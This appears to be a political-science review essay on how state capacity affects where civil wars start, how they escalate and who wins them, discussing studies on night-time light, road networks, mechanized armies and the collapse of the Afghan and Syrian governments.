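A study that counts only wars treats a country with no quarrels and a country with an angry but unarmed opposition as equally peaceful. Frank (2026) makes this criticism in a dissertation that treats civil war as a process with several stages. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch (2019), in *A Two-Stage Approach to Civil Conflict*, separate the start of a dispute from the start of violence:

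P(war) = P(dispute) × P(violence, given a dispute)

If a country has a 4 percent chance of a new dispute each year and a 10 percent chance that a dispute becomes violent, its annual risk of war is 0.4 percent. Discrimination might double the number of disputes, or bad policing might double the share that turn violent. Either would raise the risk to 0.8 percent, and researchers who looked only at wars could not tell which had happened.

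The data come from a Heidelberg project that catalogues political conflicts from 1945 to 2008. A conflict counts as a dispute only if it is over control of the government or a territory and the parties pursue it outside the normal political process. The Spanish government's conflict with Catalan nationalists counts as an unarmed dispute, and its conflict with the Basque group ETA as a violent one. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch used these data to repeat three earlier studies of civil war.

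| Condition | Start of a dispute | Turn to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ethnic group facing discrimination | More likely | No clear effect |
| Larger population | More likely | No clear effect |
| More mountainous terrain | More likely | No clear effect |
| Higher income per head | No clear effect | Less likely |
| More newspapers, radios and televisions | No clear effect | Less likely |
| More refugees from neighboring countries | No clear effect | More likely |

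If the largest group facing discrimination makes up 60 percent of the population instead of 20 percent, the yearly chance of a new dispute rises from 3.65 to 4.82 percent. The chance that a dispute turns violent hardly changes. This suggests that grievances produce disputes and weak states let them become wars.

The estimates do not support such a clean division. The effect of discrimination on disputes has a coefficient of 0.72 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. That value falls within the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of discrimination on violence, about −1.05 to 0.76, so the two effects could be equal. The coefficients for refugees are almost the same, 0.026 for disputes and 0.033 for violence, although only the one for violence is significant at the 10 percent level.

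The signs of state weakness are also indirect. Refugee flows may bring weapons and fighters across a border, but this can happen to a strong state too. The media index stands for a government's "soft power" to win loyalty through mass communication, and its effect on violence is uncertain (*p* = 0.077). Income has the most certain effect on violence. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch interpret this effect as support for the view that poverty helps rebels recruit, but it is equally consistent with weak policing.

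The finding on mountains fits Fearon and Laitin's argument less well, because they expected mountains to help rebels hide after they took up arms. One explanation is that people voice their demands openly only where the government cannot easily punish them. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch acknowledge that fear of the government can keep disputes out of public view. A strong state would then have fewer visible disputes as well as fewer wars, so its strength would matter at both stages. The data are also too coarse to separate the stages in many cases. More than a third of the disputes that ever became armed began without violence, so up to two-thirds were already violent in the year they began.

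The two camps are therefore compatible, but these results do not cleanly divide the causes of war between them. Exclusion helps to identify which groups have a reason to rebel, and state capacity affects whether a rebellion can survive. The size of the movements fits this view. Bartusevičius and Gleditsch put the median rebel force at 4,000 and the median nonviolent campaign at 100,000 participants. A small armed band depends less on a widely shared grievance than a campaign of that size does, and mainly needs to escape the police.

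The two causes probably reinforce each other. Cederman and colleagues point out that people prefer police officers from their own ethnic group. A government that shuts a group out of its police and administration will have fewer officers who speak the local language and fewer villagers willing to inform. It may closely control its supporters' districts but know very little about the places where a rebellion is most likely to start.

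## Do rebellions start where the state is absent?

If insurgents survive by hiding from the state, wars should begin in the parts of a country that the state reaches least. Fearon and Laitin's argument implies this, but they could not test it with national figures, which would look the same whether a war in a poor country began in its emptiest province or in its capital.

Comparing places within one country is a better test. The places share a government, an army, a colonial history and a national income, so none of these can explain why war starts in one and not in another. The comparison also tests the mechanism more directly, since the mechanism depends on whether the police can find a few hundred people in particular villages. But the places still differ in other ways. If an excluded ethnic group lives in remote hills, a war there could be due to the state's absence or to the group's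 grievances.

### Night-time light

Koren and Sarbahi measured the state's presence by the light that satellites detect at night. In developing countries the state usually dominates the supply of electricity, and it tends to extend the grid to places where it wants votes or revenue, is promoting development or needs to secure a frontier. Koren and Sarbahi divided the world's land into cells of about 55 by 55 kilometers and counted the lit squares, each about one kilometer wide, in every cell.

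They checked night-time light against more familiar measures of the state's presence. Places were brighter where Brazilian states paid more federal tax, where Ghanaian districts had more government employees and where parts of Andhra Pradesh, in India, had more health centers. They also compared Mizoram in India with Chin State, across the border in Myanmar. The two have related peoples, similar mountains and a similar spread of settlements. Mizoram's administrative towns are bright at night, but in Chin State only the capital, Hakha, stands out. India had built an administration across most of Mizoram, while Myanmar controlled little of Chin State.

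When Koren and Sarbahi added light to Fearon and Laitin's model for 1992 to 1999, countries with more light had fewer civil wars, and income no longer predicted onset. The coefficient on the logarithm of light was −1.03, so doubling a country's lit area cuts the odds of an onset by about half. Within countries, they found the opposite. From 1992 to 2008, the coefficient was +0.44, which means that doubling a cell's lit area raises the odds by

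*e*^(0.44 × ln 2) − 1 ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. This model compares cells in the same country and controls for their population, economic output and terrain. It counts conflicts with at least 25 deaths, of which 113 began in 898,421 cell-years, so an average cell's yearly risk was only about 1 in 8,000.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose a weak state and a strong one each have 1,000 cells.

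| | Onsets in bright cells | Onsets in dark cells | All onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 8 in 200 cells (4%) | 8 in 800 cells (1%) | 16 |
| Strong state | 8 in 800 cells (1%) | 1 in 200 cells (0.5%) | 9 |

In both countries, war is more likely to start in a bright cell than in a dark one, but the country with more bright cells has fewer wars. A cell that is bright for a weak state may also have few police by a strong state's standards.

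The main objection is that light measures development as well as the state's presence. This is especially a problem for the national result. When Koren and Sarbahi added light to the model, the coefficient on population rose from 0.20 to 1.18, almost equal in size to the coefficient on light and opposite in sign. Together, the two variables therefore come close to measuring lit area per person, which is as much a sign of wealth as of government.

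Controlling for output and population weakens the objection for the cells but does not remove it. *State Reach and Development in Africa since the 1960s* (Müller-Crepon 2021) links shorter journeys to national and regional capitals with more light and more primary schooling in the same places. If the state's arrival also brings development, it is hard to tell from light which of the two attracts violence.

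### Where the first attack falls

Koren and Sarbahi offer three explanations for their local result. The first is that rebels have to attack the state, so they go where it is. In Burundi in 1972, Hutu rebels and allies from Zaire attacked barracks and provincial offices in two southern regions and seized armories. In Angola, the independence movement MPLA began its war against Portugal by attacking police garrisons and a prison in Luanda. Towns also have money, and in northeast India, insurgents are most active around border towns, commercial centers and state capitals.

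Another explanation is that ruling elites split and begin fighting where they hold power. Idi Amin, the head of Uganda's army, overthrew his ally President Milton Obote in fighting around Kampala. Yoweri Museveni, a former defense minister, later took up arms against Obote after losing an election. At least at the start, such wars don't require a remote district where a rebel band can grow unnoticed.

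The remaining explanation is that the state's expansion itself provokes resistance. In Darfur, the Sudanese government extended its presence while pushing non-Arab groups aside. The rebels first attacked provincial authorities, police stations and military bases, rather than the Arab militias that the government had armed.

These cases weaken the claim that wars start where the state is absent more than they weaken the claim that rebels survive there. Koren and Sarbahi note that most of the wars in which rebels first attacked state strongholds later moved to the countryside. Rebels can live in the hills and attack a town, and a single cell may contain both. Wars also started more often in mountainous cells and near borders, as Fearon and Laitin would expect. A garrison town in border hills would fit all of these results.

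A government may also build up its presence because it expects a rebellion. Koren and Sarbahi think early unrest rarely leads to enough construction to change the amount of light in an area. They also use earlier values of light, which they acknowledge reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### The rebellions that go unrecorded

Data on where wars begin also leave out many rebellions. Lewis (2020), in *How Insurgency Begins*, traced all the rebel groups that formed in Uganda after Museveni took power in 1986 and found 16. The Uppsala data include seven of them. The Correlates of War data include only the Lord's Resistance Army and date the start of its war to 1993, although the group formed in 1988. Twelve of the 16 groups never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two.

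The problem extends beyond Uganda. Lewis identified 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, but only 32 percent appear in the Uppsala data, as Gjerløw points out in a note on the book. The Uppsala list requires at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so it misses groups that the state defeats quickly and fighting that no reporter hears about. Of 189 statistical studies of conflict in leading journals, 147 used Uppsala's list or one of three others with similar gaps, including Fearon and Laitin's.

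Lewis also revises Fearon and Laitin's claim that threats keep villagers from informing. Lewis finds that new rebels rarely use force against civilians, because they cannot yet tell who has informed. In the villager's inequality, *b* > *qL*, the chance of discovery *q* is close to zero at this stage, so threats do little to deter informing.

The rebels have to lower *b*, the benefit that the villager expects from informing. They do this by winning small, easy victories over government forces and spreading rumors about their strength and good intentions. Lewis argues that such rumors travel best through the kinship networks of ethnically homogeneous areas, so groups that form there are more likely to survive. Where the government has its own sources in the villages, most would-be rebels never try to rebel.

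Missing groups could bias the map of rebellion in either direction. Suppose ten groups form in a remote region and three near towns, but reporters notice only two in each. The data would show equal numbers. Such poor reporting could help produce Koren and Sarbahi's result. However, data sets also miss groups that informers betray early, which should happen more often where the state has informers. This would make rebellion look rarer than it is in those places. Lewis shows that the gap in the data is large, but we cannot tell from its size which bias is stronger.

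### Roads that serve both sides

Whether rebels can organize in a place depends on their own reach as well as the state's. In *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*, Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021) therefore study relational state capacity, the state's control over a population relative to that of its local challengers. In much of Africa, local leaders can raise money and fighters through networks of kinship and patronage that the state does not control.

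Roads strengthen both the state and rebels. A road from the capital brings police and teachers, while roads between villages help local leaders reach their followers. A simple count of roads mixes the two effects, which may be why earlier studies of Africa disagreed. Buhaug and Rød found less conflict where roads were dense, and Raleigh and Hegre found more.

Müller-Crepon and colleagues separate the effects by using travel times. For each ethnic group, let *T* be the average journey in hours from the national capital to a member of the group, and let *t* be the average journey between two members. Then

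state access = 1 / (1 + *T*)

internal connection = 1 / (1 + *t*)

relational state capacity = state access / internal connection = (1 + *t*) / (1 + *T*)

The extra hour in each formula prevents division by zero when a group lives in the capital. The next table shows how two road projects would affect an imaginary group.

| | Hours from the capital (*T*) | Hours between members (*t*) | Relational state capacity |
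|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new roads | 9 | 3 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| After a highway to the capital | 4 | 3 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| After local roads only | 9 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The highway doubles the state's relative strength. The local roads halve it, although the government has lost nothing.

To estimate travel times, Müller-Crepon and colleagues trained a neural network to read Michelin road maps from 1966. They gave each road a speed according to its quality and assumed that people walked at 6 kilometers an hour elsewhere. They compared groups in the same country and year, using data on violence from 1997 to 2016. The maps predate this violence by at least 30 years, so the violence is unlikely to have influenced the roads. They also controlled for how long each journey would take on foot, so the remaining differences in travel time mainly reflect the roads.

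Travel time to the capital appears to be a reasonable proxy for the state's presence. Müller-Crepon finds that places a shorter journey from their capitals tend to have more police, schools and public services. The average journey to a national capital in Africa fell from 11.7 hours in 1966 to 9.3 in 2016 because roads improved, people moved to towns, and governments moved capitals.

Müller-Crepon and colleagues find that a 10 percent loss of state access, or a 10 percent gain in a group's internal connection, is associated with 1.8 percent more armed groups, 1.4 percent more battles between these groups, and 1.3 percent more battles between them and the government. Controlling for night-time light and road density barely changes these estimates, so local development is unlikely to explain them.

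Larger differences in relational state capacity have less effect than the article suggests. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it is up to 350 percent higher among groups in the west than in the eastern Kivu region, where militias have fought for years. Müller-Crepon and colleagues say this difference goes with 60 percent fewer armed groups. That figure seems to come from multiplying 350 percent by the coefficient of −0.174, a shortcut that works only for small changes. With the full formula, the ratio is

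4.5^(−0.174) ≈ 0.77

which is a fall of about 23 percent where armed groups are numerous. The fall can be steeper where there are few, because the model adds one to each count before taking logarithms.

Governments may also have built roads toward groups they trusted and away from those they feared. To address this, Müller-Crepon and colleagues simulated a road network for each country. They kept the country's total length of each type of road in 1966, but placed the roads to make journeys between inhabitants as short as possible, based on an estimate of where people lived in 1880. They then calculated state access and internal connection on the simulated roads, used these to predict relational state capacity on the real roads of 1990, and included only the predicted part in the final comparison.

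If two groups are equally large and equally far from the capital, but one happens to lie on the best route between two distant population centers, the simulation gives that group a good road for reasons unrelated to its politics. With this method, a 10 percent fall in relational state capacity goes with 3.7 percent more armed groups and 2.7 percent more battles between them. The method assumes that, after controls, old settlement patterns affect modern violence only through roads. The 1880 population figures are also partly projected back from modern data, so later conflicts could have influenced them.

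The evidence is weakest for fighting against the government, the type of conflict that matters most for insurgency. The simulated roads again give an increase of 1.3 percent, but it is not significant at the 5 percent level (*p* = 0.066) and does not hold in every check. The study counts the groups and battles active in each year, so it does not separate the start of a conflict from its continuation. Some of the militias may be allies of the government.

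These findings conflict less with Koren and Sarbahi's than they seem to. Müller-Crepon and colleagues expect the few district offices and garrisons in a poorly controlled region to be prime targets. A rebellion could therefore grow where the state is weak compared with local leaders and still begin with an attack on the town that is brightest at night in the area.

### When the state arrives

The state's expansion can cause violence. *How State Presence Leads to Civil Conflict* (Ying 2021) starts from the puzzle that average tax revenue worldwide rose from 13.9 to 15.1 percent of GDP over about three decades, while insurgent incidents rose from around 1,500 to around 5,000 a year. These figures are weak evidence, since taxes and violence may have grown in different countries.

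Ying's *Govern the Ungoverned* is more informative. It compares provinces in 74 countries over 25 years, using changes in census accuracy, a measure of legibility, to see where the state's presence grew. Conflict became more likely after a large increase in that presence, particularly in the first five years. The effect was stronger far from the capital and where disadvantaged ethnic minorities lived close together. People in these places are the most likely to have had their own authorities before the state arrived.

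In a separate analysis of roads and railways, Ying found that among ethnic groups not fully part of the state's political system, those with transport links to the rest of the country were more likely to revolt than isolated groups. This may still be compatible with Müller-Crepon and colleagues' findings, because having such a link is different from being a short journey from the capital, and Ying's analysis leaves out well-integrated groups. Neither of Ying's comparisons fully rules out the possibility that governments extend their presence to places where they already expect trouble.

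Garfias and Sellars (2021) explain in *When State Building Backfires* how expanding the state can weaken a government's hold on a region. Many central governments rely on local elites, such as landowners or chiefs, to put down unrest. Centralizing reforms take power and income from these elites, who then have less reason to defend the government. People with an old grievance may see a chance to rebel, even if the reforms did not harm them.

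Garfias and Sellars's 2019 draft sets this out as a model. Villagers gain *β* from a revolt and give up the income *ω* that they could have earned. If the local elite represses the revolt, which happens with probability *p*, they also suffer a punishment *τ*. They revolt if

*β* − *pτ* > *ω*, or *p* < (*β* − *ω*) / *τ*

Suppose *β* is 10 and *τ* is 12, and villagers earn 4 in a normal year and 2 in a drought. They revolt if the chance of repression is below 50 percent in a normal year or 67 percent in a drought. If the elite is loyal and the chance is 70 percent, they stay at home in both. If a tax reform angers the elite and the chance falls to 55 percent, they still stay at home in normal years but revolt in the first drought. A reform can therefore look successful for years before it contributes to a rebellion.

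The draft tests the model in colonial Mexico, where the Spanish Crown took tax collection away from provincial elites in the eighteenth century. Villages revolted more often during droughts, but the revolts were mostly small and short. Napoleon's invasion of Spain in 1808 then weakened the Crown, and a large insurgency began in 1810. Insurgents were more active in drought-stricken districts where the tax reform had cost elites the most.

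The case fits the argument well, but the statistics on the earlier village revolts are fragile. In the simplest model for 1680 to 1808, a one-standard-deviation drop in soil moisture raised the yearly chance of a revolt by 1.6 percentage points, more than half the average risk. With geographic controls, the effect shrank to about a tenth of the average risk and was not statistically significant. The estimates come from only 28 or 29 districts.

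The Mexican case also shows that a government may firmly control a region with few officials if local elites cooperate. Sending more officials there can replace a cheap and fairly reliable form of control with one that will take years to work.

### Peace without the state

In Colombia, violence fell even though the state did not move in. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla group, declared a ceasefire in December 2014 and signed a peace agreement in 2016. The National Liberation Army (ELN), a smaller group with a similar history, kept fighting. *Peace Dividends* (Fajardo-Steinhäuser, 2024) compares 216 municipalities where the FARC had been active with 41 where the ELN had been, before and after the ceasefire.

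Local governments had long been weak in both groups' areas. In 2008 they collected around 70,000 pesos per person in taxes, compared with about 103,000 in the rest of the country. After the ceasefire, clashes between armed groups and forced displacement each fell by about half in the FARC areas relative to the ELN areas. Most of the reductions lasted until at least 2019.

Fajardo-Steinhäuser found no matching improvement in six measures of local government.

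| Measure | Change in FARC areas compared with ELN areas |
|---|---|
| Tax revenue per person | −9,000 pesos |
| Running costs of local government per person | +5,000 pesos |
| Ratio of central transfers to the municipality's other revenue | −0.05, from an average of 7.1 |
| Quality of financial management | +0.01 standard deviations |
| Quality of administration | −0.06 standard deviations |
| Compliance with national rules | +0.12 standard deviations |

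None of these changes is statistically significant. An index combining them rose by 0.067 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.17), so a large improvement is unlikely. The measures cover municipal government but not police or courts, for which Fajardo-Steinhäuser found no public data by municipality and year. Improvements that reached both groups' areas equally would not show up either.

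The state's absence in Colombia was not just a side effect of the war. Weak government and war may go together because fighting drives officials away, but if fighting had been the main obstacle there, officials should have returned once it subsided. Local government had still not improved five years later. The ceasefire also shows that violence can fall sharply while the state stays weak, if the rebels decide to stop. It does not show whether such a peace will last, and the International Crisis Group has since reported renewed conflict in Colombia.

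### Strong reach and growing reach

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: whether places with a stronger state have fewer rebellions, and whether a place becomes safer as its state grows stronger. The answers can differ for many years.

Suppose a province has a 2 percent chance of a rebellion each year. The government opens police posts and tax offices, which will eventually lower the risk to 1 percent, but resistance to them raises it to 3 percent for the first five years. The province can expect 0.15 rebellions in those years instead of 0.10. After that it can expect 0.01 fewer each year, so offsetting the early increase takes another five years. Researchers who stopped after five years would conclude that the state causes rebellion. If they compared the province with an unchanged neighbor after 20 years, they would conclude that the state prevents it.

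The studies that use censuses fit this pattern. Lee and Zhang compared countries and found less conflict where state presence was higher, while Ying looked at increases in state presence within provinces and found more conflict soon afterward. Müller-Crepon and colleagues used roads that were at least 30 years old when the violence occurred, so their results mostly reflect established reach. Koren and Sarbahi's measure of light does not distinguish a town the state has governed for a century from one it reached five years earlier.

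The evidence from within countries supports a modified version of Fearon and Laitin's argument, in which rebels benefit where the state is weaker than its local rivals, even if they first attack where it is present. But Fearon and Laitin focus on how far the state reaches and say little about how a weak state becomes strong. The early years of expansion may be the most dangerous. Ying recommends that governments negotiate with local authorities to avoid fierce resistance. This may be hardest in the most remote areas, where, as the anthropologist James Scott has argued, many communities settled to escape the state.

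## Do weak states also lose these wars?

Fearon and Laitin's 2003 article explains why civil wars start, yet scholars often cite it as though it explained why rebels win them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009), for example, lists state weakness among the possible reasons insurgents succeed, and supports this by citing Fearon and Laitin's result on the onset of civil war. The two questions can have different answers. A government that cannot find 500 guerrillas in its mountains may still hold its capital for decades, because a band small enough to hide from the police is usually too small to take a city.

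### Which rebellions grow into wars?

*Rethinking Civil War*, Webster's 2019 Duke University dissertation, separates the start of violence in a conflict from its escalation into war. The data cover movements for autonomy or independence worldwide from 1960 to 2005, with one observation per movement per year. About a fifth of the observations had at least 25 battle deaths, which Webster calls low-intensity violence, and a quarter of those reached 1,000 deaths and count as war.

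Richer states had less low-intensity violence, but where it did break out, it was more likely to become a war. Webster, who uses income as a proxy for state capacity, explains this by arguing that governments learn from violence which groups are able to fight. Once a group has shown that it can, a weak government prefers to bargain, while a strong one expects to win and is less willing to make concessions.

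The same pattern could arise even if strong states were as willing to bargain as weak ones, because strong states stop the feeblest rebels early. Suppose that 80 feeble and 20 capable armed groups form in each of two countries, and that a tenth of the surviving feeble groups and half of the surviving capable ones go on to fight a war.

| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that survive long enough for low-intensity violence | 60 feeble, 20 capable | 10 capable |
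| Groups that go on to fight a war | 6 + 10 = 16 | 5 |
| Share of conflicts that escalate | 20% | 50% |

The strong state has fewer than a third as many wars, although its conflicts are two and a half times as likely to escalate.

But Webster's evidence on escalation is fragile. The clearest result comes from a model with only country-level controls, where the coefficient on income is −0.18 for the first violence and +0.89 for escalation. That model also estimates a correlation of −1.14 between the unmeasured causes of the two steps. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so the model probably fits the data badly. When Webster adds features of the movements, the escalation coefficient shrinks to 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02. In a later chapter that follows each conflict through all its stages, richer states seem less likely to move from low-intensity violence to war. The only part of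 the finding that holds in all three models is that strong states face less low-intensity violence.

War also rarely led directly to a resolution. Of 86 periods of war, only one did, while 79 subsided into lower levels of violence. The Karen conflict in Myanmar went through 21 stages. Some of the coding looks wrong, since the data list four periods of war in Northern Ireland, where fewer than 500 people died even in the deadliest year, 1972.

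### Long wars and their winners

Poverty seems to prolong a war once it has begun. *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2004) studied large conflicts from 1960 to 2000 and found that they lasted longer in countries that were poor before the war. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) emphasizes the kind of war more. Wars that grow out of coups or revolutions tend to be short. Wars tend to last longer when rebels fund them with drugs or diamonds, or when an ethnic minority on the country's periphery fights state-supported migrants over land. By 1999, the average war in progress had lasted almost 16 years.

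The rebels' strength also matters. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) argues that strong rebels fight short wars and win concessions, while weak ones can fight on for years if they operate in the periphery, where the government cannot defeat them. Boulding's gradient leads to the same conclusion. If the two sides are evenly matched 800 kilometers from the capital, the army cannot reach the rebels' base and the rebels cannot reach the capital, so neither has to give in.

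A settlement is hard to reach because the government may not keep it. *Civil War Termination* points out that a government can go back on its concessions once the rebels have disbanded or it has regained its strength. Suppose autonomy is worth 10 to the rebels, fighting on is worth 4, and a broken deal is worth nothing. If they think the government has only a 30 percent chance of honoring the deal, it is worth 3 to them, and they keep fighting. By this reasoning, a state that is weak now but likely to recover may find it especially hard to make peace.

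Balcells and Kalyvas, in *Does Warfare Matter?*, find that guerrilla wars last longest but that governments tend to win them. Rebels win more often in conventional wars, in which two armies fight each other openly. The conditions that let a guerrilla band survive therefore differ from those that let it take power. The band usually wins only if it becomes something like an army or the government's own army collapses.

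*The Dynamics of Civil War Duration and Outcome* (De Rouen and Sobek, 2004) directly tests how state capacity affects the way civil wars end. It estimates how likely each of four endings is (government victory, rebel victory, truce and treaty) and how soon it comes. It finds that an effective bureaucracy makes a rebel victory less likely, but that a larger army does not reliably help the government win. This matches the evidence on onset, in which administration was also a better predictor than the number of soldiers.

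### Why do modern armies win less often?

Lyall and Wilson find that governments became worse at defeating insurgents as they grew richer and better armed. If stronger states won more often, the opposite should have happened. The study covers 286 guerrilla insurgencies that began after 1800, ended by 2005 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle.

| Share of insurgencies that the government won | Before the First World War | After it |
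|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

A draw, in which the government grants some of the rebels' demands, counts as a failure in these figures, so part of the fall may reflect more compromises rather than more defeats. But the fall was almost as steep for the great powers as for everyone else, so the many weak states that became independent in the twentieth century cannot explain it.

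Lyall and Wilson blame the mechanization of armies. Until the First World War, armies bought, requisitioned or looted most of their food and fodder from the people around them. This was often brutal, but it forced soldiers to deal with villagers every day, so they learned the local languages, feuds and power relations. A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply. It lives on large bases, moves in vehicles and has fewer infantry, since many of its soldiers drive and repair machines. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation". Such an army cannot tell insurgents from other villagers, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them toward the rebels.

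The difference between eras is weak evidence for this, because nationalism, mass media and decolonization also arrived in the twentieth century. A better test compares armies within the later era. For 167 wars from 1918 to 2005, Lyall and Wilson divided armies into four levels, from fewer than one vehicle per 834 soldiers to at least one per 108. Each step up has a coefficient of −0.30, so moving from the lowest level to the highest multiplies the odds of a better outcome for the government by

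*e*^(−0.30 × 3) ≈ 0.41

They estimate that the probability of victory falls by 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 89 percent. The effect is probably real in their data, but its size is very uncertain.

Several of their other results bear on Fearon and Laitin's argument. Energy use per head, the study's proxy for state capacity, had no significant effect on who won in any model. Mountains, which help to predict where wars start, did not help insurgents win them, but outside support did. A government's chance of victory was 87 percent lower when rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border than when they had neither.

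State capacity may still help in war, despite the result for energy use. A strong state that catches feeble rebels early fights only the capable ones, so its record in those wars will understate its ability. Energy use is also a crude measure of policing. Military vehicles are no better a sign of state capacity, since Lyall and Wilson found some of the highest levels of mechanization in Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen.

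Foreign armies' success rate also declined, but by less. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, examined 66 campaigns by foreign powers and found that the rate of military success fell from 72 percent before 1946 to 48 percent afterward.

Later research disputes the role of machines. Jacob Walden and Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, compared American and British battalions in Iraq by district and month from 2004 to 2008. They found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than soldiers on foot. Their explanation is that a crew behind armor has time to check a target and a stabilized gun to hit it, while exposed soldiers have to shoot back at once.

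Their main case study is an American armored brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks to clear districts, then put more soldiers on foot and set up 12 outposts among the residents. Violence declined steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that how commanders use their forces matters more than what equipment they have. The case shows that a mechanized unit can obtain local information, but local tribes also turned against al-Qaeda in those months, so the brigade's methods were not the only change.

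Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, compared the same governments and rebel groups over time from 1989 to 2016. More armored vehicles had no clear effect on how many civilians government forces deliberately killed, but rebels killed more. Mehrl suggests that the vehicles help an army fight but make it harder to gather information, and that these effects cancel out in how the army treats civilians. Rebels under greater pressure use coercion to get supplies and silence informers. Mehrl considers the wider debate unresolved, and notes that Caverley and Sechser have linked mechanization to longer wars. Lyall and Wilson's account of lost local knowledge remains plausible, but mechanization alone probably does not explain a century-long decline.

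### Are weak armies the brutal ones?

Weak states are thought to drive civilians to the rebels partly through indiscriminate retaliation. *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* (Chae, 2025) begins with two wars in which government forces harmed civilians, though one army was much better funded than the other. In Somalia in 2008, a transitional government that was losing the capital shelled residential areas, and its soldiers raped and murdered civilians. Sri Lanka's army in 2009 had about $151,000 per soldier, compared with $2,000 in Somalia. In two days of May that year, its shelling killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians near a zone it had declared safe.

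Chae argues that military capacity can either reduce or increase harm to civilians. A weak army may loot because its supplies have failed, attack the wrong people because it lacks information, or ignore orders. A strong army has fewer of these problems, but it is better able to kill civilians if its government wants them dead. Which effect is stronger should depend on how much the killing would hurt the government politically.

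To test this, Chae used data on conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. The outcome was whether government forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a year, which happened in 35 percent of the observations. Military capacity had no effect overall. But the effect on the log odds of such killings varied with democracy, measured from 0 to 1:

effect of military capacity = 16.2 − 21.8 × democracy

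The effect changes sign at about 0.74 (16.2/21.8), which is roughly 5 on Polity's scale from −10 to 10. The table shows how the probability of deliberate killing changes when military capacity rises by one standard deviation.

| Situation | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Full autocracy | +28 percentage points |
| Midway between autocracy and democracy | +10 points |
| Full democracy | −9 points |
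| Rebels linked to an excluded ethnic group | +16 points |
| Rebels linked only to ethnic groups with a share of power | −6 points |

Fearon and Laitin's picture of brutal weak armies therefore fits best for democracies and for wars against groups with a share of power. An autocracy may kill more civilians as its army improves, especially if they belong to an ethnic group it has shut out of power. Chae does find some evidence that a better bureaucracy reduces killings that do not target an ethnic group, as one would expect if officials restrain undisciplined soldiers. Brutality also does not always lead to defeat, since Sri Lanka's army won its war that same month.

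These comparisons between countries use yearly totals, which hide much of what happens during a war. Chae's measure of military capacity also combines the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. A government can report all three without being able to deploy those soldiers.

### Soldiers on paper

Afghanistan had an army of this kind. By 2021 the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the country's security forces, which officially had about 300,000 members. President Biden estimated that the Taliban had about 75,000 fighters. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on August 6 that year and entered Kabul on August 15.

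The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending there, warned for years about "ghost soldiers" who existed only on payrolls. Commanders left dead men and deserters on their lists, or invented names, and kept the pay. In 2016 SIGAR relayed a local official's estimate that about 40 percent of the forces registered in Helmand province did not exist. In 2019 the official strength of the Afghan security forces fell by about 42,000 when American officials began to count only people enrolled in a new electronic pay system. Some of those dropped from the count may have been real soldiers whom nobody had enrolled yet.

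After the government fell, its former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, said that most of the 300,000 had never existed and that the lists might have exaggerated the true number sixfold. Sixfold is a high estimate, but if it is right, the government had only 50,000 and was outnumbered three to two, instead of having an advantage of four to one.

False payrolls waste money, and they also hide how weak a post is. If a post lists 100 soldiers but has only 40, headquarters sees no reason to send reinforcements, while the Taliban in the next village can count the 40. Fearon and Laitin argue that a weak state knows less about its villages than the rebels do, and the Afghan state knew less than the Taliban even about its own army.

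Ghost soldiers cannot explain why the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, because it had held its cities for years with the same false troop lists. SIGAR concluded in 2022 that the most important cause was the American decision to withdraw. The Trump administration agreed to withdraw in a deal with the Taliban in February 2020, and Biden confirmed the decision in April 2021. By SIGAR's count, American airstrikes fell from about 7,400 in 2019 to about 1,600 in 2020. The foreign contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's aircraft then left, and remote posts could no longer count on flights to bring ammunition or carry out the wounded. A soldier who expects the next garrison to surrender gains little by holding out alone, and many units surrendered after local elders negotiated terms.

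Much of the capacity that kept the Afghan government in power was American, though it looked like the state's own until the Americans withdrew it. Much of the apparent capacity of the former French colonies in Africa may likewise have been French while France was ready to send troops.

Syria's government fell even faster. Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that had governed much of Idlib province for years, began an offensive on November 27, 2024. Bashar al-Assad fled on December 8. Assad had a large army and a feared secret police, but his conscripts were poor and exhausted. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. On December 4 Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but it came too late to make them fight. The rebels had taxed, trained and administered a small territory, so they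 may have had more usable capacity than the state in the places that decided the war.

Rebels often have to reach the capital to defeat a government, but *Capitals Under Siege* (2025) points out that many have reached it and still lost. In February 2008 Chadian rebels fought their way into N'Djamena, where troops loyal to President Idriss Déby held the palace and drove them out. Chad's state was hardly stronger on paper than Syria's, but enough of its soldiers defended the capital to keep the government in power.

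In Mali, rebels have put the capital under pressure without storming it. The military government sent away French troops and a United Nations mission, hired Russian fighters and recaptured the northern town of Kidal in 2023. In September 2025 JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, began attacking the convoys that bring fuel to Bamako, and in late October the government closed schools across the country for two weeks. The army, which had Turkish drones and Russian allies, still held Bamako at the end of 2025, but it could not guarantee that fuel tankers would reach the city from the Senegalese border.

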